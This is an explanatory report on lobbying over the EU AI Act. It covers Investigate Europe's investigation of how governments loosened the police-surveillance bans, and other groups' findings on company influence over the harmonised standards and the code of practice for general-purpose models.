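# Investigate Europe's reporting on lobbying over the EU's AI rules

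## Investigate Europe and the rules it reported on

Investigate Europe is a non-profit cooperative of journalists based in Berlin. It investigates cross-border subjects and publishes the results with newspapers and broadcasters in many European countries. Two of its investigations concern lobbying over the European Union's rules on artificial intelligence and on the data centres that AI runs on. The first, in January 2025, described how national governments loosened the limits on police surveillance in the EU's AI Act. The second, in April 2026, described a secrecy clause on data centres that Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope had proposed to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

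Much of the lobbying over AI in 2025 concerned the documents that set out in practical terms how to meet the AI Act's general duties. The best-known investigations of that lobbying came from Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Germany, two campaign groups that study corporate influence and argue for tighter rules on it. Investigate Europe is a newsroom, and its findings should be credited separately from theirs.

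### The newsroom

Investigate Europe says the idea for the organisation dates from 2015. Its founders thought media across Europe were misreporting the eurozone debt crisis, because journalists covered it from their own country's side and knew too little about the EU's institutions. The work began in 2016 as a pilot project of nine journalists, according to Journalism Directory. Two journalism organisations, Journalismfund Europe and N-Ost, hosted the project and passed on its funding until September 2020, when the team set up its own legal entity in Berlin. It is a European Cooperative Society, a form of company under EU law that belongs to its members, in this case the team. By September 2025 the team had more than 20 members in 12 countries.

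Investigate Europe's *2025 Annual Report* lists Anne-Katrin Zapryanova as managing director and Mei-Ling McNamara as editorial director. They run the organisation jointly. Zapryanova came from a French organisation that supports independent media. McNamara is a reporter and documentary maker. Her earlier work includes a two-year Guardian investigation of child sex trafficking on Facebook and other Meta platforms, according to Investigate Europe's page on her. Chris Matthews, the investigations editor, edited both stories on lobbying.

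Maria Maggiore, Leïla Miñano and Harald Schumann (2025) reported the first story, *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*. All three belonged to the original nine, and Maggiore has covered Brussels for more than 20 years. Nico Schmidt and Ella Joyner (2026) reported the second story, *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, with additional reporting by Pascal Hansens. Schmidt covers AI and surveillance from Berlin, and Joyner is a freelance journalist in Brussels and a former EU correspondent for the German news agency dpa. Investigate Europe's page on Schmidt lists a June 2019 story headlined "Facebook and Google pressured EU experts", so the newsroom was interested in technology lobbying well before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

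Investigate Europe says its reporters research a subject as a transnational team, share and cross-check the facts, write in their own languages, publish with media in their own countries, and then distribute the work through the cooperative's own channels. In 2025 the cooperative produced seven investigations and 97 coordinated publications with 43 media partners.

The method suits EU lawmaking because much of it happens in national capitals. An ambassador speaks in closed meetings in Brussels on instructions from a ministry at home, and a reporter in Athens or Paris is better placed than one in Brussels to ask that ministry to explain them. For the January 2025 story, the team analysed more than 100 documents from Coreper, the closed meetings of member states' ambassadors that prepare decisions of the Council of the EU. Eight partner outlets then published the findings, including Disclose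 in France, Netzpolitik in Germany and Efsyn in Greece. The partners in April 2026 included the Guardian, Le Monde, El País and Die Zeit.

When nine newspapers carry an Investigate Europe story, they mostly rely on the same documents and interviews, so their coverage does not amount to nine independent confirmations. The strength of the evidence depends on how good the documents are and whether outsiders can compare them with the published law.

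### Who pays for it

Investigate Europe took in €1,184,648 in 2025 and spent slightly less. Nearly all of the money came from donors.

| Source of income, 2025 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | €498,354 | 42% |
| Wealthy individuals | €496,000 | 42% |
| Other income | €85,109 | 7% |
| Media partnerships | €78,211 | 7% |
| Small donors | €26,974 | 2% |

Investigate Europe's first funders included the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (the foundation of Germany's trade union confederation), the Norwegian foundation Fritt Ord, and the Open Society Initiative for Europe (part of George Soros's network of foundations), according to TechTarget's profile of Investigate Europe. One of its later donors, the Logan Foundation in the United States, awarded it $175,000 in 2024 for two years of general running costs. None of these funders is a technology company, and Investigate Europe has no advertising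 income that one could withdraw.

Investigate Europe says that its donors have no say over editorial matters, but its disclosure rules let readers check this only in part. It names every entity that gives more than €1,000 a year, but reports gifts from private individuals as a single total unless one person's payments would exceed 10 per cent of the annual budget. On 2025 figures, one person could give up to about €118,000 without the rule requiring a name. If nobody exceeded that limit, the €496,000 total came from at least five people, and the public cannot tell from it whether any of them has a stake in technology policy.

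Donors are more likely to affect the choice of subjects than the content of a story. A grant for general costs, such as the Logan Foundation's, leaves that choice to the newsroom, whereas money for a particular theme does not. Schmidt spent 2025 as an AI Accountability Reporting Fellow of the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that supports journalism. A fellowship with that title will tend to produce critical reporting on AI, but it does not change what the minutes of a Council meeting contain.

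### An earlier case: the Energy Charter Treaty

The investigation that did most for Investigate Europe's reputation was about the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1990s agreement that lets energy investors claim compensation from states before private arbitration tribunals. In February 2021 the team published a series on how such claims threatened Europe's climate goals. Few people outside the energy business and the law had heard of the treaty. More than a million people later signed a petition for EU countries to leave it, and by November 2022 Investigate Europe was reporting that Germany and other member states were leaving.

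It is hard to say how much of this the reporting caused. Environmental groups ran the petition, and by the end of 2021 an attempt to reform the treaty from within had stalled, which gave governments a separate reason to leave. The reporting's clearest contribution was to start a public dispute over a technical text that only specialists had been discussing. The EU's rules on AI have produced several texts of that kind.

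### The AI Act and its timetable

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices and places strict duties on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or border control. It requires transparency in some other cases, so a chatbot's users must know that they are dealing with a machine, and it leaves most remaining uses alone. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. All providers of these models have some duties, and providers of the most capable ones, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", have more.

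These duties apply in stages. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, pushed back the dates for high-risk systems. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
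| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; openness rules for new chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring, education and policing (originally 2 August 2026) |
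| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Act states most of its duties in general terms. A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, use data of suitable quality, keep logs and make human oversight possible, but the Act does not specify the tests, thresholds or paperwork needed to satisfy an inspector. In EU product law, legislators usually set the requirements and outside bodies write the specifications. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, Torchio and Goodger (2025) report that the Commission followed this approach on the grounds that a law without technical detail goes out of date more slowly and that the detail requires expertise found largely outside government. Harmonised standards are to provide the detail for high-risk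 systems, while a code of practice provides it for now for general-purpose models.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the Commission has requested in support of an EU law. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards. The committee's members are experts from industry, academia and civil society who join through their national standards bodies. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

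European Commission officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and advisers. They do not write the text, but they can point out early where a draft strays from the Act. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission assesses it against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect.

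Following the standards gives a company a "presumption of conformity". If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the relevant standards, the authorities must presume that its product meets the requirements those standards cover, and an authority that thinks otherwise has to prove it. A company that doesn't follow the standards may still sell its product, but it must make its own case that the product complies, with no agreed measure of what is enough. Most companies will prefer to follow the standards, so in practice the standards' clauses become legal requirements, although no parliament has voted on them.

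According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 identifies and adopts international standards where suitable ones exist, so the European text can include choices that experts made elsewhere for other purposes. The Commission has limited this practice. It judged that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, do not match the quality management the AI Act requires, and it asked for a new standard.

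### The code of practice

The Commission published the code of practice on 10 July 2025. The AI Office, the Commission department that oversees general-purpose models, organised the work. Independent experts drafted the text over four versions, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission then endorsed it. A 2012 EU regulation governs how standards are developed, but Torchio and Goodger point out that no EU legislation does the same for codes of practice, which leaves much to the Commission's discretion.

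The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but the legal duties the code covers bind providers whether or not they sign. The code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they meet those duties, which other providers must show by other means. The AI Office also announced a one-year grace period for signatories releasing new models after 2 August 2025, and said it would be more lenient towards signatories when considering proceedings and fines. Signing does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, which the Commission says only harmonised standards can provide.

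### Why lobbying continues after the vote

Once the AI Act had passed, only a new law could change its wording, but a company that disliked a duty could still try to influence what it would mean in practice. The copyright rules left considerable room for this. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but specifies little about what the policy must achieve. The code sets out measures, and how much these require depends mostly on which data they cover.

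Torchio and Goodger found that the measures essentially cover material that a provider collects by web crawling, which means using programs to copy web pages automatically. Developers also train models on live data streams, data from connected devices and what people post on the developers' own platforms. On this reading, a company that relies heavily on its users' posts could follow the copyright chapter closely and have little to report about them. Rightsholders could still sue under copyright law, but the AI Office would have little to check under the code. Such a choice about scope can be worth a great deal of money, even if few people outside the drafting would notice it. In their brief, Torchio and Goodger favour stricter rules and thank experts from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules. They also set out the developers' worry that heavy copyright measures would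 make training data scarce.

Standards committees also favour large companies, because the work is technical and takes years, and a large company can assign staff to it more easily than a charity or a small firm can. Companies have a legitimate reason to take part, since they know how the systems work and a standard protects people only if it can be applied. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a standard that falls short of the law, but by then the text is finished and companies are waiting for it.

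The pace at which a private committee drafted the standards also helped to decide when the duties that EU legislators adopted in 2024 would become binding. Cooley attributes the delay for stand-alone high-risk systems mainly to the standards not being ready, which would have left companies having to show compliance in August 2026 without a settled benchmark. Industry and member states both pressed this point, and the EU postponed the date by 16 months. Slow drafting is common in standards work and is no evidence that anyone delayed the standards on purpose.

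## January 2025: governments and the limits on police surveillance

Investigate Europe published its investigation of the AI Act on 22 January 2025, eleven days before the first bans began to apply. Maggiore and colleagues argued that national governments, led by France, had weakened those bans during the negotiations of 2022 and 2023. They drew on the Coreper documents and on interviews with people who attended the talks, whom they quoted without naming. Partners that ran the story included EU Observer, Il Fatto Quotidiano in Italy, InfoLibre in Spain and Público in Portugal.

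The minutes are good evidence of what ambassadors asked for, and a leaked draft helps to connect those requests to what they got in the law. During the final talks between Parliament, Council and Commission in December 2023, the Council proposed its own text on the bans. Henning published that text in full on Netzpolitik in *The Member States' Wish List*.

| Subject | Council's draft, December 2023 | AI Act |
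|---|---|---|
| National security | Exempts systems that serve only military or defence purposes; leaves states' national security powers alone | Also exempts systems that serve only national security purposes |
| Live facial recognition | Allows police to look for suspects in 19 types of crime | Allows it for 16 types |
| Emotion recognition | Bans it only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions | Same |
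| Sorting people by biometric traits | Allows it where a trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Drops that exception, but exempts some police handling of biometric data |
| Predictive policing | Bans putting a person under investigation solely because of a prediction | Bans predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime |

Governments got at least as much on national security and emotion recognition as they had asked for in their draft, but less on live facial recognition and predictive policing.

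### National security

At a Coreper meeting on 18 November 2022, France's representative said the exclusion of security and defence from the law "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria backed the French position at a later meeting. A source in the European Parliament told the reporters that this had been one of the toughest battles and that Parliament had lost it.

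Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act if they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of entity operates them. Maggiore and colleagues are right that this covers private companies working for the security services, and that none of the Act's safeguards applies within the exemption. They go further than the text when they write that police with national security concerns could freely target climate demonstrations. Under the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, so the ordinary policing of a protest stays within the Act's scope. Recital 24, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that a system with both a national security purpose and a law enforcement purpose also falls under the Act.

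A government that wanted to use the exemption at a demonstration would therefore have to claim that the system served national security alone. The Act does not define national security, and the government would be the first to judge whether the claim was valid. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that the EU's Court of Justice reads the national security exception narrowly and expects states to justify it. A court could reject a broad claim, but only after someone had learned of the surveillance and sued.

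The governments of France, Greece, Portugal and Italy did not answer the reporters before publication. The French government responded a week later, when Ugo Bernalicis, a member of parliament for the left-wing party La France insoumise, raised the findings of Investigate Europe's partner Disclose. The Assemblée nationale's *Directive européenne sur l’intelligence artificielle* records the exchange. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that France had asked for exemptions, as it always does, because national security is a matter for member states. He added that parts of the regulation would have left Europe dependent on American and Chinese tools. Barrot denied Bernalicis's conclusion that the government wanted the state to be free to keep files on people's ethnicity, religion and politics.

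Barrot's answer confirms the main finding about France. Barrot also makes an argument that the article does not discuss, based on the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Some exclusion was therefore probably unavoidable, and the real dispute was over how wide it should be.

### Live facial recognition

In public spaces, the Act bans police from using "real-time remote biometric identification", which means comparing the faces or other bodily features of passers-by with a database as they pass. This is much narrower than the broad prohibition on AI in public spaces that Maggiore and colleagues describe. The ban has three exceptions: searching for missing people and for victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in 16 types of serious crime.

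According to minutes from late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list of crimes, but they mostly failed to get it. The Council's earlier position, as described in Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*, would have allowed live identification for all offences carrying a sentence of at least five years. Its December draft listed 19 types of crime. The final list drops computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods but keeps "environmental crime", which Maggiore and colleagues reasonably single out as vague.

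Greece was more successful. At the same November meeting, its ambassador "demanded an explicit exclusion" from the ban for prisons and border zones. Recital 19 of the Act states that publicly accessible spaces should not include prisons or border control. Maggiore and colleagues report the demand but not this outcome, which would have strengthened their case.

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who negotiated for Parliament, complained that the Spanish Council presidency's final text departed from the December deal on crucial points, according to Table.Media's *AI Act the hard fought compromise is in danger*. She objected mainly to the rules on biometric recognition in public spaces. This is one negotiator's account, but it suggests that governments shifted the text in their favour during the drafting that followed the political agreement.

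The article also warns that police could scan millions of faces and check them against national databases. A live system must scan everyone who passes to find one person, but the Act lets police use it only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand, except in urgent cases, and the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights. Police can use live systems only if their country has passed a law permitting it.

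The Paris Olympics are a poor example of what the exceptions allow. Maggiore and colleagues suggest that the AI video surveillance France approved for the Games could spread across the EU. But according to *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition*, by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the French sports minister had told parliament that the system involved no biometric identification. The ban on live identification would therefore not have covered it anyway. The group calls such reassurances part of a "double game", because the same government was seeking leeway in Brussels to use facial recognition.

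### Emotion recognition

Parliament wanted a near-complete ban on systems that infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data. On 29 November 2023 Denmark's ambassador argued in Coreper that any ban had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar position.

Maggiore and colleagues are right that police and border authorities may still use these systems, because the Act's ban covers only workplaces and education. Such uses count as high-risk and carry the corresponding duties. They wrongly report that companies may no longer track customers in a store to analyse what they intend to buy; the ban does not cover customers. They also call the position of job applicants unclear. The Commission's guidelines on the bans, published on 4 February 2025, treat recruitment as part of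 the workplace, so the ban applies there.

### Sorting people by biometric traits

The Act bans systems that use a person's biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation. In a document of 24 November 2023, the French government told the Council it was very important to be able to search for people who expressed a religious belief or political opinion, for instance by wearing a badge, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

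Bernalicis and Investigate Europe quote the request differently. Bernalicis left out the limit to extremism and terrorism when he read from the letter in the National Assembly. Investigate Europe's English version keeps that limit but omits a reference to "objective criteria", which Bernalicis quoted in French. Together, the two versions show that France asked to find dangerous individuals by visible signs of belief. That is narrower than a power to sort a whole crowd by religion, although the software would still have to examine everyone in view to find those signs.

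The final exception is awkwardly drafted. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in the area of law enforcement. Read narrowly, this could let police sort images they already hold lawfully, while a broad reading would mean the ban hardly binds them. Maggiore and colleagues take the broad reading and add that police will be free to collect images of anyone or buy them from companies. The Act grants no such right, and Article 2(7) leaves data protection law in force.

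### Predictive policing

Spain, which held the Council presidency in late 2023, already used algorithms to predict crime. In October its ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland spoke against a complete ban a month later.

According to Maggiore and colleagues, the final text allows crime-prediction systems as long as a human oversees them, but their account omits the ban on some uses. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, even if an officer approves the prediction. They may use software to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban mostly does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen rather than who will commit them.

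### What an exception permits

The article opens by saying that governments would have the power to deploy these technologies within days. But the Act restricted none of these practices before 2 February 2025, when it began to forbid some of them. Practices that fall under an exception remain subject to all the other laws that already applied to them.

Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer whom Investigate Europe interviewed, made the same point. Ekker is very critical of how states use algorithms, but said it was wrong to conclude that "because there are exceptions then things are allowed", since national laws and constitutions also protect fundamental rights. He expected the exemptions to have little impact in practice. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less reassured, saying that oversight mostly begins after a violation and that the people affected are often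 unable to complain. Ekker is right about the law. Van Brakel's objection is strongest for the national security exemption, because the Act does not require anyone to register the systems that exemption covers.

On 24 April 2025, France's Constitutional Council struck down the government's attempt to extend its trial of algorithmic video surveillance until 2027, according to *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique et logiciels de reconnaissance faciale*, an Assemblée nationale written question from Bernalicis.

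*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, adds bans on sexual imagery to the AI Act but leaves Article 2(3) and the police exceptions unchanged. It also postpones the high-risk duties, so police tools that are not banned will not have to meet most of the Act's other safeguards until December 2027 at the earliest.

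### Companies and the high-risk label

Most of the investigation concerns powers that governments wanted for themselves, but business interests also came up in the ambassadors' meetings. On 15 November 2023 the French delegation warned that, without wider permission to use the technologies, companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role". Maggiore and colleagues connect this to France's AI industry, including the model developer Mistral AI. Henning reported that France, Germany and Italy had also called for lighter rules on models such as GPT-4 before the final talks. The minutes show France using an argument that suited industry, but the article cites no document in which a company asked it to do so. In May 2025 Bernalicis asked the government which companies it had consulted in preparing its position.

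The article also criticises a rule that lets companies decide whether their own products are high-risk. In the Commission's original proposal, every system intended for a listed use, such as hiring or policing, was automatically high-risk. The final rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*, lets a provider conclude that its system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

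- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that turns scanned job applications into a table might qualify for the exemption, but one that profiles the applicants could not, because the Act always treats profiling in a listed use as high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, register it in an EU database and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. Maggiore and colleagues are right that the company decides first, but they do not mention the four conditions or the rule on profiling. They also overstate the protection the high-risk label brings by listing court authorisation among its requirements. The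 Act requires prior authorisation for certain biometric searches, not for high-risk systems in general.

Investigate Europe quotes a paper from Parliament's legal service that criticised the "high level of subjectivity left to companies" and found it at odds with the Act's aim. The concern is that a company that would bear the cost of the high-risk duties also decides whether they apply. *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (Schmalenberger, 2023) describes a request to Parliament for what is probably the same paper. Parliament replied that its lawyers had adopted no formal opinion, and it published an informal paper of 13 October 2023 on the classification rules. An informal paper carries less weight than a formal opinion, but a legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2024) shared the lawyers' concern, warning that the exceptions could let dangerous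 systems escape regulation.

Parliament shared responsibility for this rule with governments. AlgorithmWatch's *Statement with 118 organizations* blamed both the Council and Parliament for introducing it. Parliament's lead negotiators kept the exemptions despite their own lawyers' criticism, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported that the three institutions had agreed on wording for Article 6 by late October 2023. That was weeks before the ambassadors' meetings that dominate the article.

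How much the rule exempts will depend partly on guidance about terms such as "narrow procedural task". The Commission was due to issue guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. It published a draft in May and invited comments until 23 June, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026).

The 2026 amendments kept self-assessment and its four conditions but reduced what companies must disclose. The Commission had proposed ending registration for systems that providers exempt through self-assessment. Legislators kept registration, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. Under the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, a provider must still give its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status,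 and the condition it relies on. The public can therefore see which condition a company relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies. Entries for police, migration and border systems go into a non-public section of the database, under a provision that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

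## 2025: technology firms, the code of practice and the standards

Companies play a small part in Investigate Europe's story on the AI Act, but they were the main subject of two investigations by other groups in early 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January on the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, and in April it reported with LobbyControl on the code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Corporate Europe Observatory later worked with Investigate Europe on the data-centre story of April 2026.

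### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) compiled its own. It lists 143 people: those who said on LinkedIn that they worked on the committee, others whom members' posts clearly described as involved, and a few found through conference profiles.

| Interest | Members identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
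| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other or not stated | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory reaches its figure of 55 per cent by adding companies and consultancies together, which counts consultants as representatives of industry. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) repeated the figure in Euronews. Interviewees said that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where they have no office, but nobody has established how many of the 24 consultants do such work, because they need not declare their clients.

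The sample is also incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that the committee had more than 200 registered experts, so the researchers probably missed over a quarter of them. The researchers saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises membership online, but there may be one, since a consultant looking for clients has more to gain from a LinkedIn post than a civil servant does.

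In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), surveyed the committee's members about the interests they represented. The European Commission later cited the results as showing that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, although in January 2025 it had acknowledged that industry was the majority. The results are on a platform that only members can open, and the Commission did not give the number of replies or define "independents". Both figures could be right if the survey counted consultants as independents, because companies alone account for only 38 per cent of Corporate Europe Observatory's list.

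A head count is a rough guide to influence, because national delegations cast the votes in JTC 21 and a multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory found that corporate interests held 56 per cent of the seats on the national AI committee in France, 50 per cent in the UK and 58 per cent in the Netherlands. According to the group's press release, *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Microsoft employees regularly head the German, British and Irish delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed at home and keep to it, but usually has a strong say in forming it.

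One anonymous expert described a meeting in which people from seven countries backed the same view, though "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen experts from different countries but the same company defend each other's comments. An officer on one national committee said that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the text. A few well-funded experts can have a lot of influence in a group that small. But large companies don't hold all the influential posts, as Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management and quality management.

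### The dispute over an international standard

The strongest evidence that companies tried to shape a particular text concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Commission judged unsuitable for the AI Act. An expert who sits on both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that large US technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also JTC 21's editor for the same item.

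In the international standard, "risk" means risk to the organisation, which would let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own lost profit. The AI Act uses the word to mean risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 decided to review the international text line by line and depart from it where the Act required.

The companies therefore lost the main argument, but the international text remained a starting point, and the dispute delayed work on quality management for more than a year. By late 2024, more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, said global companies want European standards "as close to international standards as possible". Companies that sell the same product on several continents have an ordinary commercial reason to want this, but the similarity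 also gives an advantage to whoever wrote the international version.

### The Commission's defence and the complaint to the Ombudsman

In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials defended industry's majority as "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. They said that more fundamental rights experts were taking part than in other product safety work, and that the Commission was following the drafting more closely than usual. Asked about a full committee meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024, they replied that the Irish standards body had chosen the venue and that a university had hosted the next meeting, in Bath.

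The Commission also wrote that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produced "or the way in which they produce it". Corporate Europe Observatory disagreed and complained to the European Ombudsman on 16 July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It based these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

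The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho called the Commission's statement difficult to reconcile with recent case law. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 2016 that the Commission must monitor such work in detail, and in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

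In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted the duty to monitor. Seven of its officials were registered as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the technical requirements were. But the Commission refused to open up the process. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the public's right to see the law does not extend to drafts and minutes. It also said that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards.

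The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the declaration rule, but it does not justify keeping the experts' employers secret, since disclosure would exclude nobody. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. It also said it could not look up the experts' employers itself, because the members' platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

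The Commission attached a separate answer from CEN and CENELEC. Under their rules, only the bodies that cooperate on a standard can see the working documents, but anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry. They said they had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, through a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

One of their confidentiality rules is narrower than *Bias baked in* suggests. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the code of conduct as forbidding participants to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation. The full sentence, which the Commission reproduces, applies this ban to people who use meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Even so, an expert from a non-profit organisation told the researchers that the rules were too broad to allow any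 discussion of who sat on the committee.

Anjinho wrote again on 30 April 2026 that important questions about transparency remained. In the letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require releasing minutes and participant lists.

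On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). Anjinho concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the bodies for more openness and suggested how. The European Ombudsman's press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put that request in its headline. The decision thus rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the Commission had acted wrongly but gave some support to its demand for openness. The Ombudsman's summary contains no finding that large companies dominate JTC 21.

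### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC were due to finish the standards by August 2025. That April they told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. In October their technical boards took exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed drafts that pass the public enquiry to skip the final formal vote.

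If a draft skips the vote under the faster procedure, JTC 21 will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version. An outside group, such as a charity, may therefore find a flaw during the enquiry and still see the standard published uncorrected.

In July 2025 companies were pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the AI Act, and the Commission said it would not, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later the Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which led to the amending law of July 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that the Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support. The final law postponed those duties to fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028.

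Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 to keep the work at international level. *Bias baked in* cites no document that supports this. An honest disagreement about an unsuitable text would also have caused the year-long delay over ISO/IEC 42001.

### How the code was drafted

The code of practice was finished much faster, in under a year. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). *Bias baked in* had predicted that the model providers would do most of the work. The providers did not draft the code, but they had better access to the experts who did.

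*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, uses interviews with participants and leaked lobby papers to describe model providers' access to the drafting of the code of practice. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, and invited the model providers to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of those invited to the workshops.

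The other 350 or so organisations attended large online meetings. They had to submit questions in advance through a polling tool, and the AI Office normally considered the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

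Google, by contrast, complained at a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Other stakeholders did outnumber model developers, but most of them could not speak.

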